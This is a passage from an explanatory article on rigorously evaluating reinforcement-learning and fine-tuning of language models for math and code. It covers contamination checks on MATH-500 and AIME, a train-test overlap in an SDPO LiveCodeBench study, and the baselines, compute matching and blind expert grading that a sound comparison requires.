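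Cutting off the end of each problem can reveal which ones a model has memorised. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem, it still answered 58% of MATH-500 problems correctly, but none from AIME 2025. The greater difficulty of AIME problems explains part of the contrast, but a model should seldom be able to answer a question it hasn't seen when the final fifth is missing. A low score doesn't prove that a test is free of contamination, since a model may have learned from a similar problem that it can't recite.

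Another check is to test the model on newer problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning. It scored higher than the original model on AIME 2024 (30.7% vs. 20.7%) but slightly lower on AIME 2025 (7.8% vs. 8.7%). Other models trained this way showed the same pattern, whereas models trained by SFT on stronger models' reasoning chains improved on both competitions. Each competition has only 30 problems, so no single pair of scores is conclusive. The result doesn't contradict the physics study, where GRPO carried over better than SFT, because these SFT models had different starting points and much larger training sets.

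### New tests are not new problems

The programming test for SDPO overlapped with the training data, though it can look independent. Hübotter and colleagues used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, each with test cases that a correct program must pass. They trained the model on all 131 problems using a random half of the test cases, then scored it on the same problems using the full set. SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%.

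Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment, training on half of the problems and testing on the other half. They trained three models four times with each method. The table shows the change in accuracy after 200 steps, in percentage points.

| | SDPO, unseen test cases for training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
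| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

All the test cases for a problem check the same specification, so a program that passes half of them usually passes the rest. The original test therefore measured how well the model learned the training problems. SDPO's lead on that test also depended partly on when the comparison ended, which was after about 80 steps. SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems at that point, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps on both Qwen3 models.

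With only about 65 new problems, the Qwen3 models' small losses and GRPO's small gains could be chance. The difference between a gain of 17 or 18 points on training problems and none on new ones is too large to be chance. A laboratory that expands its data can get a similarly misleading gain if it trains on one version of a problem and tests on another with different numbers, so all versions of a problem should be on the same side of the train-test split.

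### Comparisons that a convincing study needs

The trained model should first outperform the untrained model given the same examples in its prompt. On the sail problem, a worked solution in the prompt produced a good part of the gain that one might otherwise credit to training. Both models should also be tested with the same answer format, length limit and number of attempts. Two studies reported GPQA Diamond scores almost ten points apart for the untrained Qwen3-4B, possibly because such settings differed, and that gap is as large as many reported gains.

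If the method uses generated reasoning chains or questions, the evaluation should include a baseline model trained on the human examples alone, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and equally careful hyperparameter tuning. Without this baseline, nobody can tell what the generated material added.

The methods should also use equal amounts of computing, including what is used to generate and check data. In the physics study, GRPO took 640 GPU-hours and each SFT run took between 4 and 20, not counting the generation of the teachers' chains. A curve of accuracy against computing time is better than a single comparison because which method is ahead can change with more computing, as it did between SDPO and GRPO.

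Tests in other scientific subjects show which abilities the training damaged. SDPO lowered average scores by 7 to 17 points outside its training field, and a test of that field alone would not have shown this.

Finally, experts should grade a sample of chains from before and after training, without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include questions that both models answered correctly, because explanations can get worse while answers get better, as they did on the medical exam questions. If 30% of the chains from before training are flawed, grading 75 chains from each model would reliably detect a rise to about 52%, but could easily miss a rise to 40%. At $10 a chain, grading all 150 would cost $1,500.
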